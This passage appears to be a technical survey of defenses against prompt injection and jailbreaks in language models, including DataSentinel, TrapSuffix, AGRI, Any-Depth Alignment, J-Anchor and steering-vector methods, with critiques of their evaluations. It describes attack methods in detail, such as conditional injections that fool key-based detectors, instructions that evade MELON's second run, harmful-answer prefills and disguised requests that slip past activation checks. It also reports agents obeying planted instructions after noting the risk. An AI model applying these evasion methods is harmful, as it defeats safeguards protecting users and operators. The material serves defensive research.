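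$$\min_g \Big[\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k, g(d\oplus x_c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y, f(s\oplus x_c))\big) + \beta\,\ell(k, g(d\oplus x))\Big].$$

The simulated attacker chooses $x_c$ to make the detector return the key and the application do the attacker's task. The defender adjusts the detector so that it drops the key for $x_c$ but still returns it for $x$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these aims.

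The simulated attacker was weak. It could change only the string that connects the clean text to the planted instruction, and by default it had 10 GCG steps in each of three rounds. The detector had 500 training steps per round. The whole process took about three hours on a rented GPU and cost 90 cents.

DataSentinel nevertheless did very well in its first tests. It wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of clean documents and missed at most 7 percent of injections from nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues then tried two handwritten adaptive attacks and one gradient attack, always with sentiment analysis as the planted task. The detector caught every handwritten attack. It missed 87 percent of the gradient attacks when the user's task was also sentiment analysis, but at most 6 percent when the user's task was different.

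Liu and colleagues explain this exception by noting that an attacker who only wants a wrong answer to the user's own task can change the data, as with adversarial images, without planting an instruction. Such an attack contains no competing instruction for a detector to find.

A month later, the same five researchers and a colleague published a more pessimistic paper, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025). They found that existing defenses did worse than their inventors had reported once the tests included adaptive attacks and a wider range of tasks.

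### The key is in the attacker's prompt

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural reason why this kind of detector fails. The attacker doesn't know the key, but the detector reads the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt. The attacker can therefore plant an instruction to return the key if the prompt asks for one, and to do the attacker's task otherwise. The detector returns the key and passes the document as clean. The application's prompt doesn't ask for a key, so the application's model does the attacker's task.

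The detector can thus miss an injection in two ways. With probability $\epsilon_1$ it ignores the planted instruction and returns the key as the operator asked. With probability $\epsilon_2$ it follows the planted instruction. An ordinary injection gets through only in the first case, but an adaptive one gets through in both, so its chance of escaping detection is

$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2.$$

Training the detector to follow injections more readily lowers $\epsilon_1$ but raises $\epsilon_2$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts $\epsilon_1$ from 20 to 1 percent and raises $\epsilon_2$ from 70 to 97 percent. The share of ordinary injections that the detector misses then falls from 20 to 1 percent, but the share of adaptive injections it misses rises from 90 to 98 percent. A test that used only ordinary injections would show the improvement but not the increase in missed adaptive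 injections.

Choudhary and colleagues first checked that the detector got the key by following the attacker's instruction. They told it to add a word the operator had not asked for after the key, and it returned both in 94.8 percent of trials with 500 random keys. They then compared DataSentinel's detector with the untuned Mistral model it came from, using seven planted tasks.

| Measure | Untuned model | DataSentinel |
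|---|---|---|
| Clean documents wrongly flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Ordinary "combined" injections missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive injections missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning made the detector less robust. The last row supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because the untuned model missed few attacks only by flagging nearly everything, including clean documents, which made it unusable as a filter. Liu and colleagues had measured false alarm rates of at most 10 percent for ordinary known-answer detection, so the two studies' untuned detectors were not equivalent. The tuned detector's failure doesn't depend on this comparison, however, and the attack needed no gradients or access to the weights.

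The detector did best when the planted task was summarization, but it still missed 46.5 percent of those attacks. Liu and colleagues had trained it on summarization tasks, so overfitting may have added to the structural weakness.

To check whether injections that got past the detector would still work on the application, Choudhary and colleagues tried the same documents on four larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. With sentiment analysis as the planted task, the attack scored 93.8 percent on Claude without the DataSentinel detector and 88.8 percent with it.

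One of the handwritten attacks Liu and colleagues tried had used almost the same conditional idea, and their detector had caught all of it. Choudhary and colleagues worded the condition differently, and the detector missed 93.7 percent of their injections with the same planted task. Because a defense can catch every injection with one wording and miss nearly all with another, a test of a single wording is weak evidence of how well the defense handles the underlying idea.

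The operator can't move the key out of the attacker's reach, because the detector has to read the key and the document together. According to Choudhary and colleagues, keeping the wording of the key request secret wouldn't help either, because an attacker can still look for text that makes a model behave differently in the two prompts. Training on examples of the attack might stop those examples, but attackers can express the same condition in many other ways. The training would also have conflicting aims, because the detector has to follow planted instructions in general but not ones that ask for the key.

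Nasr and colleagues also beat DataSentinel, using reinforcement learning. The defended model was assigned either sentiment analysis or spam detection, and the attack made it do the other task. The attack got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense. One successful text gradually redefined the task so that judging sentiment became a step in deciding whether something was spam, without ever telling the model to ignore its instructions or return a key.

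The conditional weakness also appeared in MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice. On the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with one to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the operator concludes that the returned text contains an injection. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of MELON, because some injections happened to work only on the first run. An attacker who knew the design could add text telling the model to produce only a summary on the second run, which raised the success rate to 95 percent.

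Choudhary and colleagues recommend no longer requiring the detector to follow planted instructions. It would then classify documents as clean or contaminated in the usual way, which removes this weakness but leaves others. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, such a detector caught 61 percent of ordinary injections. After the attackers adapted, it caught 1 percent of injections aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10 percent of those aimed at the Llama agent.

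### Defenses that interfere with the attacker's text

Operators can also try to disrupt the attacker's text instead of competing with it. AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation into the user's message. Reš and colleagues tested it on 33 open models with 22 types of fixed jailbreak and scored the answers from 0 to 10 for compliance with the harmful request. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, while scores for ordinary questions barely changed. Some jailbreaks still produced fully harmful answers.

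*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that a search for an adversarial suffix either fails or produces a suffix that the operator can recognize. The idea resembles the honeypots for image classifiers, which Carlini broke by using the honeypots to learn what to avoid.

The defenders choose 100 "trap" strings that are rare in ordinary text. They train the model so that suffixes containing a trap score better in the attacker's search than nearby alternatives, but not well enough to produce a harmful answer. The training also makes the gradients point toward the traps.

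Another part of the defense makes the model respond to a trap with something harmless that isn't a refusal. Some attack programs treat any answer without a refusal as a success and stop searching. On two of the three defended models, every answer that AutoDAN counted as a success was harmless, and on the third 96 percent were. But an attacker can avoid this by checking whether the answer is harmful.

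Du and colleagues tried five suffix attacks on three models, with 100 harmful requests each. Their summary reports an average success rate "below 0.01%", but their results give the average as the fraction 0.01, which is 1 percent. This rate also leaves out successful jailbreaks whose prompts contain a trap string. The attacks produced 124 harmful answers, and the filter traced 109 of them. Counting all 124 gives a success rate of about 8 percent, compared with 53 percent for the undefended models.

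That is still a large improvement, and an operator who checks for traps before answering could block the traced attacks too. But 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks came from one attack method. The filter traced only 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four methods.

False alarms could also be a problem. Du and colleagues flag any prompt that contains a trap token, and suggest choosing a threshold that at least 80 percent of ordinary prompts don't exceed. This rule alone could let the filter flag up to one in five ordinary prompts.

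The adaptive tests covered only GCG attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one test, the attacker knew some or all of the traps and avoided them. None of these attacks succeeded on a sample of 25 requests, regardless of how many traps the attacker knew. The share of suffixes containing a trap fell from 64 percent when the attacker knew a fifth of the traps to zero when the attacker knew them all. An attacker who knows every trap can therefore remove the trace completely, and the defense then depends entirely on the attacker's search failing.

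Du and colleagues also let an attacker who knew all the traps run for up to 4,000 steps, and the success rate stayed at zero. This tests persistence better than the usual 500 steps. Suffixes optimised on the undefended models also failed on the defended versions, which suggests the training does more than confuse the search.

But GCG was a poor choice for finding the defense's limits. It succeeded on only 28 percent of requests to the undefended Qwen model, while a random search called JSAA succeeded on 94 percent. JSAA was also the only attack to produce untraced jailbreaks on the defended Qwen model, at a rate of 5 percent, even without adapting to the defense. A stronger test would give JSAA the list of traps and the same larger budget. A result of zero on only 25 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

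The training slightly lowered some scores on ordinary tasks. Qwen fell from 82.6 to 78.4 percent on a set of science questions, and Vicuna fell from 54.6 to 50.4 percent on a broad knowledge test, though Llama 3's scores changed little or improved. Du and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that search for a suffix step by step, which excludes jailbreaks that rely on the prompt's meaning, such as the spy-thriller story that got past Robust Prompt Optimization.

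## Prefilled answers as a defense

Text in a prompt is only one part of what the model has read. The opening of an answer influences the model more strongly, because the model continues from it as though it had written those words itself. An operator can start the answer with a refusal and an attacker can start it with an agreement, so the defense depends heavily on which of them the software allows to write the opening.

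### Why the first words matter so much

Qi and colleagues made models without safety training look safe by prefilling an apology, but the result depended on the wording. "I apologize" alone left about 14 percent of answers harmful on both models, far more than when "but I cannot" followed it. A model can still help after apologizing, but it rarely does once it has written that it can't.

Safety-trained models tend to produce the same words on their own. Given the same 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

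To see how far into an answer safety training reaches, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and ran them through a safety-trained model and the base model it came from. At each position $k$, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

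Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. Human-written example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring rarely penalizes how it would continue after one.

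An attacker can exploit this gap by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of such an answer, the trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent on several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which helps most when the prefill is short. With 500 tokens prefilled, a Gemma model trained this way refused only 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests.

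### Who writes last

A defensive opening works if the operator alone can write it. If a customer can prefill the answer too, the order of the two texts matters. Write $x$ for the request, $s_o$ for the operator's text and $s_a$ for the attacker's. The model may receive either

$$x \oplus s_o \oplus s_a \quad\text{or}\quad x \oplus s_a \oplus s_o.$$

In the first case, the attacker writes last and can continue the operator's refusal with text that reverses it. In the second, the operator writes after the attacker, as with a shield prompt, and can try to interrupt an answer that has already gone wrong.

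An attacker wants the same thing every time, but an operator who started every answer with "I cannot" would have a model that refused everything. A useful defense therefore needs either an opening that leaves the model free to help or a way to decide which answers to prefill.

### Openings for an agent's reasoning

An operator defending against prompt injection has an advantage, because an outsider who plants text in a web page can't write the start of the agent's reasoning. SAFEPATH uses this advantage by starting the reasoning on every turn with a general thought about safety, worded the same whether the agent has read a malicious email or a harmless one.

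Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, proposed a more selective defense called Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. The probe computes

$$z = w^{\top} h + b,$$

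where $h$ is the activation just before the model starts to respond, and $w$ and $b$ come from training. A higher $z$ means that an injection is more likely.

The probes worked well on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Dong and colleagues tested them on combinations of tasks, attacks and system prompts in which all three were new. Given a random exposed turn and a random clean one, the best probe for each model scored the exposed turn higher 93 to 98 percent of the time.

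Many of these models obeyed the injections anyway. Dong and colleagues read the reasoning from 634 turns in which the probe had correctly raised the alarm, and found two main problems. Sometimes the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In other cases it did mention the risk, but the agent went ahead and followed the planted instruction. AGRI tries to connect the signal to the action in three steps:

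1. Before each turn, the probe estimates the probability that the latest tool result contains an injection.
2. If the estimate is above 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about not following injected instructions.
3. The software keeps adding this passage for the next three turns, in case the attack takes several turns to unfold.

Dong and colleagues tested AGRI on six models, using eight of the hardest combinations from AgentDojo. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

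| Defense | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 43.2% / 93.8% | 44.0% / 70.6% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 38.8% / 72.2% | 31.2% / 92.8% | 26.3% / 65.9% |
| Reminder after each tool result | 18.2% / 68.0% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 15.0% / 66.3% |
| SAFEPATH | 42.5% / 59.9% | 20.2% / 78.7% | 33.1% / 55.7% |
| AGRI on every turn | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 7.0% / 56.0% |
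| AGRI when the probe fires | 2.9% / 69.1% | 3.0% / 88.2% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

A specific opening reduced attacks far more than a general one. SAFEPATH's general opening lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by only about 5 percentage points, while AGRI's specific passage nearly stopped the attacks, even when the software added it on every turn. The probe mainly helped preserve ordinary performance. Adding the passage on every turn lowered gpt-oss-20b's ordinary performance by about 15 points, compared with about 4 when the software added it only after an alarm.

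Dong and colleagues conclude that AGRI preserves ordinary performance better than the alternatives they tried. It did better than SAFEPATH on five of the six models, but worse than a plain warning in the system prompt on five of the six. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from 291 runs. On some models, AGRI also had little room to improve on a simpler defense. On Qwen3.5-27B, a reminder after each tool result cut successful attacks from 34.6 to 0.1 percent, and AGRI cut them to zero.

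These injections were fixed in advance. Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until they worked on undefended agents, and the probes still detected nearly all of them. In another test, adding a sentence that asked the model not to represent its awareness of the attack had little effect on detection. But they acknowledge that neither attack was optimised against the probe or AGRI, and both tests measured detection, not whether the defended agent would obey the injections.

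### AGRI under an adaptive attacker

Russinovich ran the missing test while evaluating CounterSteer, a steering defense competing with AGRI. He trained new probes and rebuilt the rest of AGRI from its published description. He then used AutoDojo's attacker, which starts with four standard injections and rewrites them for up to six rounds against the defended agent.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
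| Fixed attacks with AGRI | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Adaptive attacks, no defense | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Adaptive attacks with AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary performance kept with AGRI | 78.0% | 100.0% |

On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI still stopped most attacks and did slightly better than CounterSteer, which let through 17.5 percent. But with AGRI the agent lost more than a fifth of its ordinary performance, and the added passage led it to reread material so often that its context grew about tenfold. Dong and colleagues had found that the same model kept about 95 percent of its performance with AGRI. Russinovich used a different set-up and his own version of AGRI, so both figures may be right for the systems tested.

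AGRI did much worse on Qwen3-30B, although it caused no measurable loss in ordinary use. About 86 percent of the attacker's success there came from the four starting injections rather than from clever rewriting. These injections differ from the fixed attacks in the first row and give the attacker several chances at each case.

Russinovich found that the probe often fired and the software added the passage, yet the agent carried out the attack anyway, with the passage still in place. A prefilled thought makes some continuations more likely, but the model can still reason from "I should not follow injected instructions" to the conclusion that this particular instruction is part of the job. How often this happens varies greatly between models, so an operator can't assume that AGRI will work as well on one model as it did on another.

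### Reopening the decision partway through

AGRI assumes that the attacker can't write the opening of the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues designed their defense, Any-Depth Alignment, to work even when the attacker has written hundreds of tokens of the answer. It relies on the assistant header, a few special tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. Safety training teaches models to refuse immediately after this header, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it again in the middle of an answer.

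In the simpler version, called "rethinking", the software pauses at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy, which the user never sees, and continues the original answer.

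In the second version, the software adds the header and applies a linear probe to the model's activations there to decide whether the answer so far is harmful, without having the model write anything more. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on 600,000 positions from about 30,000 conversations, and the probes classified new positions with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. Probes applied to the latest word of the answer did consistently worse, which suggests that the header brings out a judgment that is hard to detect elsewhere.

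Checking later also gives the model more to judge. A cleverly worded request may look harmless, but 200 tokens of harmful instructions are easier to recognize. The second version therefore also helped against jailbreaks that use only the user's message. Zhang and colleagues report that it cut the average success rate of several well-known ones, including GCG and PAIR, from over 50 percent to below 3 percent.

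To test the defense against prefilling, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They used the beginnings of these answers as prefills. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of prefill. With rethinking, it refused more than 95 percent of the time even after 500 tokens. With the probe version, the open models refused almost every time, even after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

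Rethinking depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse. It performed worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, although the probe still worked on that model. A simpler method, asking the model whether its previous answer was harmful, did nearly as well on one Gemma model. It stopped 95 to 99 percent of 500-token prefills, but it raised refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from 14.0 to 20.6 percent.

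The prefills in this test were not designed to get past the defense. An attacker who knew about the check would need text that stops the model from refusing at the second header as well as the first. DataSentinel's attackers had a similar task, since they needed text that had different effects in two prompts, and they managed it with ordinary wording. The task may be harder here because the harmful answer is visible to the model at the second header, but measuring how much harder would require an attack designed to prevent refusal at both headers.

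### Restoring a refusal that has faded

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, studied a model's internal activity as it read an attacker's prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely later. One score tracked refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another tracked words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

Both scores fell as the prefill got longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal score had dropped to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harmfulness score was still above its usual level for those requests.

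J-Anchor tries to bring the refusal back. It reads both scores at the assistant header, before the attacker's opening begins, and compares them with the scores for 500 harmless prompts. If neither score is unusually high, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal score,

$$z^{\star} = \rho \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}}),$$

where both scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token of the prefill, the software adds enough of the refusal direction to the activations to make up any shortfall. It does the same once the model starts writing for itself, but only when the refusal score drops below its original level.

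Suppose the refusal score at the header is 1 and the harmfulness score is 2. With $\rho = 3$, the target is 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.5 partway through the prefill, the software adds 5.5. The target is six times the original refusal score, so J-Anchor strengthens the refusal beyond its original level, although Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring the original refusal. They found that raising $\rho$ too far makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

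They compared J-Anchor with Any-Depth Alignment on four small open models. For each test request, the attacker prefilled the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by a model with its refusals removed. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | No defense | Rethinking | Header probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
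| Gemma-4-E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

All three defenses did far better than the steering methods in the same comparison, which let through 68 to 94 percent of the attacks. The steering methods push activations toward refusal but were not designed to counter prefills. One of them, AlphaSteer, cut the success rate of a one-line prefill on Llama from 65.2 to 20.5 percent but made almost no difference against the 500-token prefill.

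J-Anchor's supposed advantage is that it interferes less with harmless requests. Yang and colleagues tested this with 250 safe questions from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They used two models to label each answer as a refusal or not, and their labels differed sharply for the header probe.

| Model | Header probe, first judge | Header probe, second judge | J-Anchor, first judge | J-Anchor, second judge |
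|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60.4% | 12.8% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 3.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The first judge found that J-Anchor refused fewer safe questions than the header probe on every model, while the second judge found that the probe refused fewer. The probe can stop an answer partway through, and the judges may have treated useful but unfinished answers differently. Because the judges' counts conflict, they don't establish which defense interferes less with answers to safe questions.

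The comparison was also hard on rethinking, which refused 25.6 to 48.0 percent of the safe questions according to the first judge. Yang and colleagues used a broader list of refusal words on harmless requests than on harmful ones, which makes false alarms more likely without improving protection. They also checked every 25 tokens. An answer of 250 tokens then goes through ten checks, and if each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the whole answer would have a chance of

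$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

An operator can reduce this by checking less often, at the price of letting a harmful answer run for longer before stopping it.

The header probe reduced accuracy more clearly on some mathematics problems. On a set of 100 harder ones, it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 92 to 80 percent, while J-Anchor lowered it to 90 percent. The probe did not change Llama's accuracy.

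Yang and colleagues also tested whether J-Anchor's effect depends on the refusal direction by pushing the activations in random directions instead. On three of the models, many attacks still succeeded. On Gemma, the random pushes stopped nearly all of them. Almost any push of that size seems to have been enough on Gemma, so J-Anchor's perfect score there is weak evidence that the defense works through the refusal direction.

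### The request as a way around the check

No attacker adapted to J-Anchor in these tests, but its design suggests that one might start with the request. J-Anchor takes its reading before the prefill, so nothing in the prefill can change that reading, but the attacker also writes the request. If a reworded request looked harmless enough at the header, J-Anchor would never switch on to resist the prefill. Yang and colleagues used plainly harmful requests throughout, so testing a disguised request with a prefill would tell us much more than testing a longer prefill.

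Mitra (2026) makes a general version of this argument in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. Many defenses check whether the model's activations resemble those for harmless text, and act only if they don't. If an attacker can produce activations that pass the check, the defense does nothing. Repeating the check at every token doesn't help as long as the activations keep passing.

Mitra tested four existing defenses that steer a model's activations and reported that prefilling got past all of them. Mitra also proposed a probe that reads the first few tokens the model writes after the prefill. The probe seemed to cut prefilling's success rate from 68 to 8 percent on a Mistral model and from 53 to 0 percent on Llama. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that the experimental results were not supported because of errors in the evaluation code. The results are therefore not evidence for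 the probe or against the other defenses.

Mitra maintains that the theoretical argument still stands. It does as a conditional statement, but it is nearly true by definition, because a check that an attacker can pass will let that attacker through. The harder question is whether an attacker using only text can produce activations that pass the check and still get a harmful answer. Mitra's experiments were meant to show that prefilling does this. AlphaSteer's failure on long prefills in Yang and colleagues' tests is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't show that the activations looked harmless.

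The argument applies equally to a probe run on the answer after it has begun. Such a probe has more evidence, but an attacker may still find an answer that is harmful to the reader but that the probe classifies as harmless.

### Removing the option to prefill

A company that hosts a model can avoid much of this by refusing prefilled answers, but some have accepted them. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let Claude's customers prefill answers to make the model easier to steer, and Zhang and colleagues were able to prefill Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Providers can change their rules from one model to the next, so these examples may not reflect what they accept now.

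Removing the option to prefill answers stops customers from dictating how an answer begins. It also protects the operator's own opening, because nobody else can then follow it with text that reverses it. This is a firmer barrier than a probe, since ordinary software can reject the request before it reaches the model.

Customers can still influence the opening through the prompt, such as by adding an adversarial suffix. They can also request many answers to the same prompt and keep one that happens to start in a way the provider doesn't want. Qi and colleagues list this as another result of shallow alignment. The fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues placed in users' messages worked on several models even though it was never part of the answer. The underlying weakness remains in each case, and the attacker has lost only the most direct way to exploit it.

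When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. If a provider sells fine-tuning, a customer who can't write the opening of an answer may therefore still be able to train the model to write it.

The change does not protect models that people download. Whoever runs the model can prefill whatever they like. They can also leave out Any-Depth Alignment or J-Anchor, because both run alongside the model and are not part of its weights. These defenses can therefore protect a hosted service that accepts prefills, but not a copy on the attacker's computer.

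A ban on prefilled text also restricts defenders. A company that builds an agent on another company's hosted model might want to start the agent's reasoning with a warning whenever the agent has just read an outside document. If the provider rejects all prefilled text, the company has to put the warning in the prompt, where it competes with the attacker's instructions. The provider could keep the defense available by offering a fixed set of openings that customers can turn on but can't edit.

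## Steering vectors as a defense

An operator can influence a model without adding text, by changing the activations it computes as it reads and writes. People who can only supply text can't directly reverse such a change. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses this advantage to make a chatbot's answers less useful to competitors who want to train their own models on them. A customer can tell the chatbot to ignore a style instruction in its prompt, but can't directly access a style that the operator adds through the activations.

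### Computing a steering vector

Most steering vectors, like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, are the difference between two average activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a made-up example with two shows the arithmetic.

Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the steering vector is

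$$r = (5, 6) - (2, 2) = (3, 4).$$

Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The product $x \cdot \hat r$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along that direction. It is 7.8 for the average harmful request and 2.8 for the average harmless one. Suppose the model refuses whenever this product is above 5.

A jailbreak might disguise a harmful request so that its activation is (1, 3). The reading is then 3.0, and the model complies. To prevent this, the operator can add a multiple of the vector to every activation:

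$$x' = x + \lambda r.$$

With a strength $\lambda$ of 1, the disguised request moves to (4, 7), its reading rises to 8.0, and the model refuses it. But the average harmless request moves from (2, 2) to (5, 6), where the average harmful request was before steering, so the model refuses that too.

An attacker who can edit activations does the reverse, removing the component along $\hat r$. For the average harmful request, this leaves (0.32, −0.24), whose reading is zero, and the model complies.

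A user who can only write prompts has a harder task, because the operator's edit raises every reading by 5. The user needs a prompt whose reading before the edit is at most 0, rather than at most 5, and such a prompt may not exist.

Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes work by suppressing the model's activity along the refusal direction, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*. Text can therefore have much the same effect as editing the activations, at least on an undefended model.

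### Adjusting the strength to the request

A steering strength that stops a difficult jailbreak may be far too high for an ordinary question. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust the strength for each request. They found that jailbreaks further from refusal need stronger steering before the model refuses them.

They start with two directions. The rejection direction $d_R$ runs from harmful requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it refused. The other direction, $d_H$, runs from harmful requests that the model answered to harmless ones that it answered. For a new request, they measure its positions $p_R$ and $p_H$ along these directions and calculate two strengths:

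$$\lambda_R = w_R\, p_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\, p_H + b_H.$$

To fit the first line, they recorded how strong a push each of a set of harmful requests needed before the model refused it. For the second, they used harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused and recorded the push each needed before the model answered. The edited activation is

$$h' = h + \lambda_R\, d_R + \lambda_H\, v_H,$$

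where $v_H$ is the part of $d_H$ that lies along $d_R$. Both pushes therefore act along a single line, and the second offsets the first when a request looks harmless.

Zhao and colleagues tested three open models on seven published jailbreak methods and on safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Jailbreaks stopped, no defense | Jailbreaks stopped, AdaSteer | Safe questions answered, no defense | Safe questions answered, AdaSteer |
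|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 92.8% |

(The first Llama figure is the mean of the seven published scores, because the average printed in the paper, 38.1 percent, does not match them.)

AdaSteer's gains were uneven. On Llama, it raised the share of enciphered requests stopped from 0 to 82 percent, but on Gemma it stopped 86 percent of GCG attacks, slightly fewer than the 90 percent that the undefended model stopped.

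The "adaptive" in AdaSteer's name refers to how the defense adjusts to each request, not to an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the formula could target the measurements that set both steering strengths, because the wording of a request can affect them. A harmful request that looked harmless enough along $d_H$ would weaken the push toward refusal. The seven published attack methods used to test AdaSteer were not designed to do this, so the results provide little evidence of how hard it would be.

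### How CounterSteer finds its direction

CounterSteer, the defense against prompt injection that Russinovich published in September 2026, avoids this problem by applying the same edit to every tool result. It has no detector for an attacker to fool. It does need a direction that controls whether the model obeys planted instructions, and Russinovich finds one for each model in five steps:

1. Run the agent on closely matched cases in which the planted instruction varies in tone, in the action it requests and in how much authority it claims. In some cases, the user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions.
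2. Average the activations over the planted text for cases where the model obeyed and for cases where it resisted, and subtract.
3. Check that separate parts of the data give similar directions, and that the direction still tells obeyed from resisted instructions at a level of claimed authority left out of the calculation.
4. Subtract the direction in new cases, which must make attacks succeed less often, and then add it, which must make them succeed more often. In neither case may the agent simply stop acting.
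5. Recalculate the direction on the full set of cases and choose the strength.

The fourth step matters because a direction can reveal an attack without influencing the model's response. One candidate separated new attacks cleanly, but steering along it left their success rate at about 30 percent. The direction Russinovich chose for Llama-3.1-8B passed the test. Adding it raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent. On Gemma-4-31B, a direction could pass only half the test, because the model already obeyed every planted instruction and attack success could not rise. Random directions of the same size did not raise attack success on any model.

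In use, the software edits each token of a tool result at three layers while the model reads it. With $\hat d$ for the direction, $\sigma$ for the usual spread of activations along it and $\alpha$ for the strength, the edit is

$$h' = \|h\| \cdot \frac{h - \alpha\sigma \hat d}{\|h - \alpha\sigma \hat d\|}.$$

The fraction gives the new direction, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ restores the original length. If $h$ is (3, 4), $\hat d$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha\sigma$ is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). The real edits are large, with $\alpha$ about 8 on gpt-oss-20b and 12 on Qwen3-30B.

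Russinovich tested five models on 180 cases from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, and three of the models against the AutoDojo attacker, which rewrites its injections for up to six rounds.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defense | Fixed attacks, CounterSteer | Ordinary performance kept | Adaptive attacks, no defense | Adaptive attacks, CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 17.5% |
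| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
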